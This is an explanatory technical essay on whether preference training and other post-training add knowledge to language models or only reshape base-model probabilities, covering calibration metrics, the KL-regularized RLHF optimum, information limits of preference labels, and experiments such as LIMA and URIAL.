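# Whether preference training gives a language model new knowledge or only reshapes its output probabilities, and what it does to calibration where the model knows little

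## What post-training changes and how confidence is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, on example answers, human preferences, or tasks where a program can check the result. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are post-trained models.

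Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds. Some hold that nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and that post-training changes only how the model presents it. If so, post-training could make a model sound more confident without making it right more often, and the harm would be greatest on subjects where pretraining text was scarce. Testing either claim requires specifying what "know" and "confidence" mean, because each word covers several things that researchers measure separately.

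### The stages of training

A base model continues text, and pretraining gives it no special tendency to answer a question and then stop. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, also named Bush, but then gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

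Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining, learning to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard recipe, starting from OpenAI's GPT-3 and an SFT dataset of about 13,000 prompts.

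People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so the next step collects comparisons. Labelers see several outputs for the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

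P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two responses have equal reward scores, a labeler is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one. If one response leads by two points, the predicted chance that the labeler prefers it is about 88%. The score reflects what labelers like, which includes accuracy only to the extent that labelers notice it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to earn high scores. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximizes has two parts:

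average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second part is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the starting model, which is normally the SFT model. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model's scores are accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. *Back to Basics* (2024) says the text loses coherence without the penalty. The penalty matters to the question of whether preference training adds knowledge because it keeps the final model's probabilities close to those the starting model already had.

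Standard RLHF is cumbersome because it holds four models in memory at once (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. They rewrote the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, which turns training into a classification problem over preference pairs. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model's probabilities.

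In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker replaces human preference. It marks each answer right or wrong, for example by running a program against tests, and the mark is the reward. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2's developers chose RLVR over RLHF because every prompt in their training set had an unambiguous check, and a reward model would only have added noise. Many developers combine the methods. In Lambert's summary, SFT teaches the question-and-answer format, preference training mostly changes style, and RLVR improves performance on tasks whose answers can be checked.

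### Three senses of knowing a fact

A model that gets a question wrong may still have knowledge of the answer in a weaker sense, and much of the dispute about post-training depends on which sense of "knowledge" a writer means.

In the weakest sense, a model knows a fact if the fact is stored in its weights. Researchers can't read facts directly from the weights, so they use proxies. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the source text up to the point where the fact appears. They counted a fact as stored if the model supplied it in more than half of its gradable attempts on either of two such tasks. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of three open models to tell right answers from wrong ones. For 9% of questions, the classifier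 scored the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 samples.

A fact is reachable if some prompt, or enough repeated sampling, brings it out. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Whether a fact is reachable depends on the set-up as well as the model's weights. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models did 6.9% worse on average at recalling facts when they were forced to skip their written reasoning. It also depends on k. A program that picked at random from a hundred plausible years would hit the right one at least once in 256 tries about 92% of the time, without knowing the date.

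Last, a fact may be given, meaning that the model produces it in its ordinary answer to a plain question. A user who asks once sees only that answer.

The gaps between these senses are large even in strong models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the test facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without a reasoning step. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either task, but counted as recalled only if the model answered four different questions correctly. Two of those questions reversed the fact, for example by giving a band's first venue and requiring the band's name.

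Those who hold that post-training adds almost nothing are talking about stored and reachable facts. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, show how the argument runs. They gave three open models a reward for each correct answer to a factual question, a form of RLVR, and tested them on facts absent from the training questions. Accuracy in the ordinary answer rose by about 27% in relative terms. Yet when the researchers drew 256 samples per question, the models from before this training could usually reach the same facts, and they describe the training as "unlocking rather than acquiring" knowledge. (Their starting models had already gone through instruction training, so the comparison is between two post-trained models and leaves the base model out.)

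Those who think post-training adds something substantial argue that a model that used to answer wrongly and now answers rightly knows more by any test a user could apply. Both camps can accept all the figures in Yang and colleagues' study, and some of their disagreement may come from not separating facts from skills. Lambert describes post-training as drawing out potential that the base model already has, but he rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis, the stronger claim that post-training teaches little beyond style and format. His counterexample is a base model that trains on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, learns to write out long chains of reasoning, and then scores higher on a whole range of reasoning tests. This is evidence that the model gained a skill, but it doesn't show that the model learned a new fact about the world.

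### Three measures of confidence

Answer probability is computed from the model's output distribution. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. Long answers have small products, so many studies use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can compare the probabilities of the options.

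Sampled agreement needs only the model's text. The researcher asks the same question many times and records how often the most common answer appears. Stated confidence is even more direct, since the researcher asks the model for a percentage or for words such as "fairly sure". *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) includes a review that groups the methods in the same way. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) combined approaches in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability of the reply "True".

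These measures can disagree about the same answer. Suppose a model puts 50% on "Washington" and 45% on "George Washington" as the name of the first US president. The answer probability of its top reply is 50%, but sampled agreement is about 95% if the researcher counts the two wordings as one answer. The measures can also disagree when the model writes out its reasoning first. Once the reasoning has named an answer, the tokens that repeat it have probabilities close to 100%, but a fresh sample may reach a different answer.

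Stated confidence is a less direct measure than answer probabilities because a figure such as "95%" is itself text that the model generates. Post-training can change how readily a model writes high numbers without changing the probabilities of its answers. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's post-trained models on short factual questions and found that all of them stated more confidence than their accuracy justified. But when the researchers asked each question 100 times, the frequency of o1-preview's most common answer roughly matched its accuracy, so whether that model appears well calibrated depends on the measure used.

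Studies disagree on whether stated confidence or token probability is the better measure in general. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, who found stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence, but other studies have found the opposite. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found one cause of the disagreement. They held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring its probability. Across five post-trained open models and four question sets, the mean answer probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The choice of context reversed which measure looked better calibrated in 8 of 20 comparisons. "Answer probability" is therefore an incomplete description of a measure unless the study also reports the prompt.

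### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines this as P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite test can check every value of p, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. A calibrated model's points fall on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

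ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

For example, a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them at 90% confidence and 40 at 60% confidence. It gets 45 of the first group right (75%) and 24 of the second (60%), so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

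Real bins can be much worse or much better calibrated than that. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports stated confidence for several commercial post-trained models. In the test's clean condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or above. Its mean confidence on those answers was 98.5%, and 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 such answers with a mean confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% were right.

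A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Discrimination is the extent to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better.

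The same 100 answers show how the three numbers come apart. The answers stay fixed and only the confidence attached to them changes:

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 75% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |
| 69% on all 100 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |

Lowering 90% to 75% corrects the calibration without changing discrimination, since the answers stay in the same order. Giving every answer a confidence of 69%, the overall accuracy, also brings ECE to zero but removes all discrimination.

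### Thin domains and confidence smoothing

A thin domain is a subject, language or set of facts that the training data covers sparsely. Outside researchers can rarely count the relevant training text, so they use proxies. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses languages such as Yoruba, and Calderon and colleagues compare popular facts with obscure ones. A model can still store a fact that its training data covers sparsely. The strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested stored obscure facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points.

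Confidence smoothing is a working term, not an established one, for a model's confidence becoming more even across subjects, so that it sounds about as sure where it knows little as where it knows much. This may not show up at all in the overall ECE. For example, a model might give every answer 70% confidence on a test split equally between two subjects, and be right 90% of the time in the subject it knows well and 50% of the time in the one it knows little about. Its ECE would be zero over the whole test but 0.20 within each subject, because it is underconfident in the first and overconfident in the second.

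Label smoothing has a similar name but is different. It is a training technique that replaces the usual target, which puts all the probability on the correct label. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) defines the new target as a weighted average of the usual one and a uniform distribution. With four options and a weight of 0.1 on the uniform distribution, the correct option's target falls from 1 to 0.925 and each wrong option's rises from 0 to 0.025. Label smoothing restrains overconfidence, and some researchers use it to remedy the miscalibration that SFT can cause.

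Any finding about post-training and confidence therefore needs to be labeled with the kind of training and the measure of confidence used. The first question is whether post-training gives a model knowledge that its base model lacked or shifts probability among answers the base model could already produce. The second is whether it raises confidence more than accuracy, especially in domains where the model knows little.

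## What the training objective implies about new knowledge

The main theoretical argument that preference training adds no knowledge starts from the RLHF objective, which is average reward minus a KL penalty. The exact solution to this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Training can therefore make a rare answer common, but it can't produce an answer that the starting model would never give. The algebra is correct, but it is harder to tell how much follows from it, because language models give almost no text a probability of exactly zero and the rewards may contain information that the model lacked.

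### The optimum is a reweighted starting model

Let x be a prompt and y a complete answer. The starting model gives y the probability π0(y|x), the trained model gives it π(y|x), and the reward is r(x,y). For each prompt, the aim is to find the π that maximizes

Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln[π(y|x) / π0(y|x)]

Both sums run over all possible answers. The first is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. The solution is

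π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The factor exp(r(x,y)/β) grows exponentially with the reward, and it grows faster when the penalty is weak. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x,y) = β ln[π*(y|x)/π0(y|x)] + β ln Z(x). Putting this in place of the reward turns the objective into

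β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum at π = π*.

If π0(y|x) is zero, then π*(y|x) is also zero, however large the reward, because putting any probability on such an answer would make the KL penalty infinite.

Z(x) cancels when the comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use this form, here for answers a and b:

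ln[π*(a)/π*(b)] = ln[π0(a)/π0(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

Suppose the correct answer starts at a probability of 0.05 and the most popular wrong answer at 0.60. The wrong answer is 12 times as likely, so the correct one overtakes it once the reward gap divided by β exceeds ln 12, or about 2.5. If the correct answer starts at one in a billion instead, that ratio must exceed about 20.2. The table gives the correct answer's final probability in both cases, assuming all the wrong answers receive the same reward.

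| Reward gap ÷ β | Correct answer starting at 5% | Correct answer starting at 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 2.5 | 39% | 1 in 82 million |
| 5 | 89% | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1 in 45,000 |
| 20.2 | over 99.9% | 37% |

The reward lead required is 20.2 times β. When β is 0.1, that is about two points, enough for labelers to prefer the correct answer about 88% of the time. So with a weak penalty, the formula allows even an answer that starts with a one-in-a-billion probability to become the model's most likely answer.

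Truth doesn't appear in the formula, only reward. When labelers can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, the two earn equal rewards and their ratio stays where pretraining left it. When labelers prefer the wrong answer, it gains on the right one. (The same reweighting also moves the model's confidence, since reward differences now affect its answer probabilities.)

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a stronger penalty gives the evidence less weight, so a strong penalty allows only a modest update.

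They preferred this reading because reward maximization without the penalty has an optimum that puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring text, or splits it among several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty prevents it by making the training target a whole distribution.

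On the Bayesian reading, preference training can add knowledge, although it cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero. Bayesian updating is the standard account of how people learn. A doctor who gives a diagnosis a 5% chance, sees a test result and moves to 90% has learned something from the test, even though the diagnosis was on the list from the start. In preference training, the reward plays the role of the test, so whether the model gains knowledge depends on what the people or programs behind the reward knew.

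Korbak and colleagues took the reward model as given, and they list among the limits of their account that it is only a proxy for what people want and that those people often disagree. They also couldn't explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, average reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

### Elicitation and creation

Language models compute token probabilities with the softmax function, whose output is always greater than zero. Every finite string therefore has some probability under every such model, including the correct proof of a theorem that nobody had proved when the model was trained. Samplers that discard unlikely tokens can reduce an answer's chance to exactly zero, but the model itself still assigns it a positive probability. The rule that a string with zero probability before preference training keeps zero probability afterward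 is therefore true, but it rules out almost nothing.

Li and Liu replace strict support, meaning everything with a probability above zero, with what they call accessible support. This is the set of behaviors that a model can produce in practice under finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Training that makes behaviors within this set more reliable is capability elicitation. Training that enlarges the set is capability creation. They distinguish four regimes:

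- Demonstration-covered elicitation, where the base model already produces the behavior regularly and training stabilizes it. Much instruction following and formatting belongs here.
- Tail reweighting, where the behavior is rare in a single attempt but turns up in repeated sampling. Rewards can make it common and produce a large jump in benchmark scores.
- Barrier-crossing discovery, where success depends on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling can't reliably complete. Reward alone isn't enough, and training needs help from search, tools or feedback on the steps.
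- Unsupported behavior, where the base model offers nothing to reinforce. Li and Liu define this regime as the limit in which the starting probability reaches zero.

Both SFT and reinforcement learning can fall into either regime. SFT trains the model to imitate example answers, which may come from experts, a stronger model or a long search. In the notation above, it is equivalent to a reward of β ln[p(y|x)/π0(y|x)], where p is the distribution of the example answers. This reward grows without limit as the starting model's probability of an answer shrinks, so SFT can move the model toward text it would almost never have written. Reinforcement learning that stays close to the starting model may add nothing new, even when scores rise sharply.

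Accessible support has no fixed boundary, because what counts as accessible depends on the sampling budget. Li and Liu present it as a diagnostic idea without a unique way to measure it. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, derive an upper bound on the chance of success when a search finds no correct answer. For 8,192 independent samples, the 95% upper bound is about 0.00037 per sample, or 1 in 2,700, but the true chance could be far lower, such as one in a billion.

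The distinction also fits skills better than facts. A model that guesses at random among a hundred plausible years gives the true one a 1% chance. That puts the true year well inside accessible support, so training that raises its probability to 99% would count as elicitation, even though the information about which year was right came from the rewards.

A small experiment on a personal blog, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, comes close to this case. The task was to memorize a random value between 1 and N, and over 60 training runs with three learning methods the results matched theory. A model trained on the value itself learns it in a handful of episodes, while a model trained only on whether its guesses are right needs a number of episodes proportional to N. The value was random, so pretraining can't have supplied it. This is a toy task, but one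 counterexample is enough to show that "training adds no knowledge" doesn't follow from "training only reweights".

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula treats each prompt separately, as if training could set the probability of every answer independently. But a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that raises the probability of one answer also changes the answers to other questions. Korbak and colleagues note that the ideal distribution may be impossible to reproduce with any setting of the weights. Sharing weights can help, by extending good behavior to questions outside the training set, or it can make other answers worse.

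Wu and colleagues prove that when the reward is simply right or wrong, exact reweighting multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is never below 1, so pass@k can't fall for any k. They then compared models before and after RLVR, drawing up to thousands of samples per question. One model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. The starting model had already been post-trained on another model's reasoning. Sampling luck would produce some gains and losses, but is unlikely to produce such a lopsided count. Training evidently did something other than reweight, and on balance it reduced the number of questions the model could solve.

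Many training runs use no KL penalty. The optimum then depends only on reward, though the starting model still affects how long training takes to reach it. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure toward collapse comes from maximizing expected reward, and a KL penalty only opposes it. The paper finds that during idealized training without a penalty, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly. If being right earns the same reward in both cases, the one-in-a-billion answer from the earlier example would need about eight times as much of this change as the answer that starts at 5%. Stopping early therefore works much like a penalty. In practice, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

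Keeping the penalty doesn't guarantee varied answers either. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that when the penalty is weak and all correct answers earn equal rewards, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated. In the formula, equal rewards leave the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers unchanged, so whichever one the starting model favored remains more likely.

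Training can also run for many rounds, each using the latest model as its reference. ProRL periodically resets the reference this way. If each round reached its optimum with the same rewards, n rounds would multiply an answer's starting probability by exp(n × r/β) before rescaling. A gap of 2.5 in r/β per round would make the one-in-a-billion answer as likely as its rival in the ninth round. The penalty in each round limits only that round's movement, so the model can be far from the base model even when its KL divergence from the latest reference is small.

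### How much a preference label can carry

Preference labels also carry little information, which is another reason to expect training on them to add little new knowledge. A label that marks one of two answers as better carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin flip. Identifying one year among a hundred equally likely ones takes log2(100), or about 6.6 bits. A single written demonstration that states the year supplies all of that information, while comparisons need at least seven perfect labels.

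Real labels are noisier. In the RLHF studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, labelers agreed with each other 68% to 72% of the time, and with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, but if a label picked the truer of two answers 72% of the time, it would give about 0.14 bits of information on which answer was truer, and identifying the year would take at least 46 labels.

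Correctness rewards are about as sparse. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts one bit per attempt in RLVR. One of the company's experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits (40 kilobytes). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with RLVR, used 5.3 million attempts, or about 660 kilobytes. To test whether learning from so little information requires few trainable parameters, Thinking Machines used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the smallest add-on, with about 3 million parameters for a model of 8 billion, did as well as training all the weights.

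These totals are large enough to hold some facts, but far too small to hold an encyclopedia. In principle, 300,000 perfect labels used only to teach dates could settle about 45,000 dates. In practice, labels also reflect tone, length and helpfulness, and many repeat information the model already has.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why so few bits can change a model so much. Pretraining supplies information about every token, most of it irrelevant to any particular task, while a reward supplies very little information, all of it about success at the task. On this account, reinforcement learning works when the needed change is only a few bits away from the base model, and fails when the task requires many bits, as learning a language from scratch does. The post is explicitly speculative, but a calculation in Wu and colleagues' appendix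 supports the general idea. If the correct answers to a question have a total starting probability of c, the smallest KL divergence that makes the model always right is −ln c nats. This is 4.3 bits if the starting probability is 5%, and 30 bits if it is one in a billion.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a set of comparisons can support at all. In their model, the starting policy picks answers without any information about their quality, so all improvement has to come from the labels. They prove that

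gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence allowed during training, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The part that depends on K has the square-root form that Korbak and colleagues had left unexplained. The other part grows very slowly with data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of ln M by only about 40%.

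To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human labelers, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and used those to pick the best of up to 8,192 sampled answers. The best gain for each amount of data followed the predicted curve closely, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. Nobody has yet shown that the curve holds when humans provide the labels and the language model itself is trained, which the researchers leave to future work.

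Their proof relies on true rewards being independent across answers, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. This matters for thin domains because isolated facts are somewhat similar. Learning that one composer was born in 1685 doesn't help with the birth year of another. If few prompts concern a subject, few labels can bring in its facts, and the labelers also need to know those facts or look them up. Informed labelers can still teach a model something if the correct answer is among the options they compare, whether the model sampled it or someone added it from a person or a stronger model.

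### The base model barrier

When the model has to produce the correct answer itself, an answer with a low starting probability can take many attempts to appear. An answer at 5% has an 81% chance of appearing at least once in 32 attempts. If DeepSeek had spent all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's attempts on a single question, an answer at one in a billion would have had about a 0.5% chance of appearing. The reweighting formula doesn't account for this difficulty, because it includes the reward of every answer, even those that training never samples.

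In March 2026, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved how steep the cost can be. Their setting is simpler than a real language model:

- The model writes N tokens from a vocabulary of k, and training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of frozen features.
- Each prompt has exactly one correct answer, and the reward is 1 for that exact answer and 0 for anything else.
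- Some setting of the layer scores each correct next token above every alternative by at least a margin γ, provided that the tokens before it are correct.

If the base model gives the correct answer to a prompt a probability of at least α, a form of policy gradient, the family of algorithms behind RLHF and RLVR, can raise that probability to 1 − ε. This takes on the order of (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee covers new prompts from the same source, so the improvement goes beyond memorizing the training prompts.

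The bound on the error over all prompts uses the likelihood quantile. If prompts are ranked by the probability the base model gives the correct answer, the quantile at level ε is the probability at the boundary between the lowest fraction ε of prompts and the rest. For example, if the correct answer gets more than 2% on nine prompts out of ten and less on the others, the quantile at 0.1 is 0.02. The number of queries needed to get the error below ε scales with one divided by the quantile. When the base model does no better than blind guessing on the hardest prompts, that number is k^N, which grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

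Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove lower bounds showing that, in some cases, no method that relies on whole-answer rewards, including policy gradient, can succeed with substantially fewer queries. Better pretraining isn't a general way around this barrier either. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labeled examples, the quantile can be as low as under blind guessing, whatever the pretraining algorithm. With many more, pretraining alone reduces the error to about ε, leaving little for post-training to improve. These are worst-case results, so real tasks may be easier.

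A process reward, which marks each token as correct or incorrect so far, reduces the worst-case number of queries from about k^N to about N × k, with the same 1/γ² factor in both. For the 128 tokens and vocabulary of 32 used in one simulation, k^N has 193 digits and N × k is 4,096. In four of the 32 clusters of simulated prompts, the base model gave the correct answer a probability below one in a trillion. Training with whole-answer rewards did not raise this probability in any of the four, while process rewards raised the average across them.

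They also compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 500 mathematics problems. Post-training raised the likelihood quantile on most problems, but on the hardest ones both versions scored zero. This is consistent with the theorem but only weakly supports it, because they drew just 64 answers per problem. By the bound Wu and colleagues use, 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%, which is far from the barrier.

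The theorem matters more for long derivations than for facts. A year or a name takes only a few tokens, so k^N stays fairly small. With a vocabulary of 100,000, blind guessing finds a one-token answer after about 100,000 tries, which is inefficient but possible. Unrelated facts are difficult for a different reason: the more of them a single layer has to separate, the smaller the margin γ becomes, so training takes more work as the list grows. In both cases, the new information comes from the checker. A checker that marks every token effectively supplies the answer, after up to k guesses per token.

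## Experiments that adapt base models with little data

Post-training can add knowledge in principle, but the mathematics doesn't show whether it does in practice. One way to find out is to test how little it takes to turn a base model into an assistant. If a thousand examples or a short prompt is enough, the argument goes, the base model must already have held nearly all of the assistant's knowledge.

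### One thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this argument its best-known form and called it the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining. Alignment, the paper's word for post-training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

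"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes training Meta's base model LLaMA 65B with SFT on 1,000 prompts and answers. Three-quarters of these came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in the tone of a helpful assistant. They used no preference data or reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, an RLHF model, in 58% with Google's Bard, and in 43% with GPT-4, the leading model in 2023.

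Two further experiments supported the hypothesis. Training a smaller model on up to 16 times as many examples left its helpfulness scores flat, but using better answers and more varied prompts raised them. Adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training data, hardly enough to teach a model to converse from scratch, raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%.

The crowd workers, though, chose the answer they liked better, often on open-ended requests such as parenting advice or a stand-up routine, and nobody scored the models on a test of facts or mathematics. The results show that 1,000 examples can teach a strong base model to answer in a way people like, but they are much weaker evidence about where its knowledge came from.

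### A prompt in place of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, adapted base models with a prompt and no training. The 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, consists of a description of the assistant's role and three sample questions with answers in the style of ChatGPT. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the models' answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including factuality and safety. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, compared with 4.44 for its developer's SFT version. Llama-2 70B averaged 4.74 with the prompt, compared with 4.67 for its RLHF version. The weaker Llama-2 7B averaged 4.33 with the prompt, slightly below its RLHF version's 4.47 but well above the 2.90 it scored without the examples.

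A prompt doesn't change the weights, so any knowledge in these answers came either from pretraining or from the thousand tokens of the prompt. Prompting is therefore cleaner evidence than LIMA. However, Lin and colleagues say that training may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" also measured which tokens post-training changes. Llama-2-7b-chat answered 1,000 prompts. At each position, the base model received the same prompt and the answer so far, and ranked the possible next tokens. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Tokens ranked below the top three mostly related to style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Two pairs of base and SFT models gave similar results.

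These percentages are easy to overinterpret. The base model was continuing text that the chat model had started, so a high rank shows only that the base model could reach the answer from a good opening, which it might never have produced by itself. Ranks also don't measure probabilities. If the base model gives the right name a 40% chance and the chat model gives it 95%, the position counts as unchanged, although the chat model is much more confident. Even a few changed tokens can matter, because a single token can decide whether an answer is right.

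### What a new final layer recovers

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a token. The problem asks for the total cost of some pastries. Llama-2's chat version adds $204, $160 and $330 and gets $694, but the base model's top choice for the first digit of the total is 8.

Chen and colleagues wanted to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final matrix turns that list into a score for every possible next token. They froze the base model's layers and trained only the final matrix, so that the model's token probabilities came as close as possible to those of the post-trained model. They counted whatever part of alignment this recovered as superficial, because the layers still processed the text exactly as they had after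 pretraining.

With Llama-2-chat as the target, the new matrix recovered all of the gains in safety and detoxification. The rate of harmful answers on one test fell from 66% to zero for the 7B model and from 80% to zero for the 13B model. It recovered only 58% of the gain on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The same experiment on two other models left a larger gap in mathematics:

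| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, new final matrix | GSM8K, post-trained | Share of GSM8K gain recovered | Share of TruthfulQA gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% | 94% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 25% | 74% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 38% | 74% |

(The TruthfulQA test used only 100 questions, so its percentages are rough.)

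Chen and colleagues attribute the remainder to deeper knowledge, meaning a better ability to reason and to combine information from the context. But a change deep inside the network could also make better use of what the network already represents, without adding anything new.

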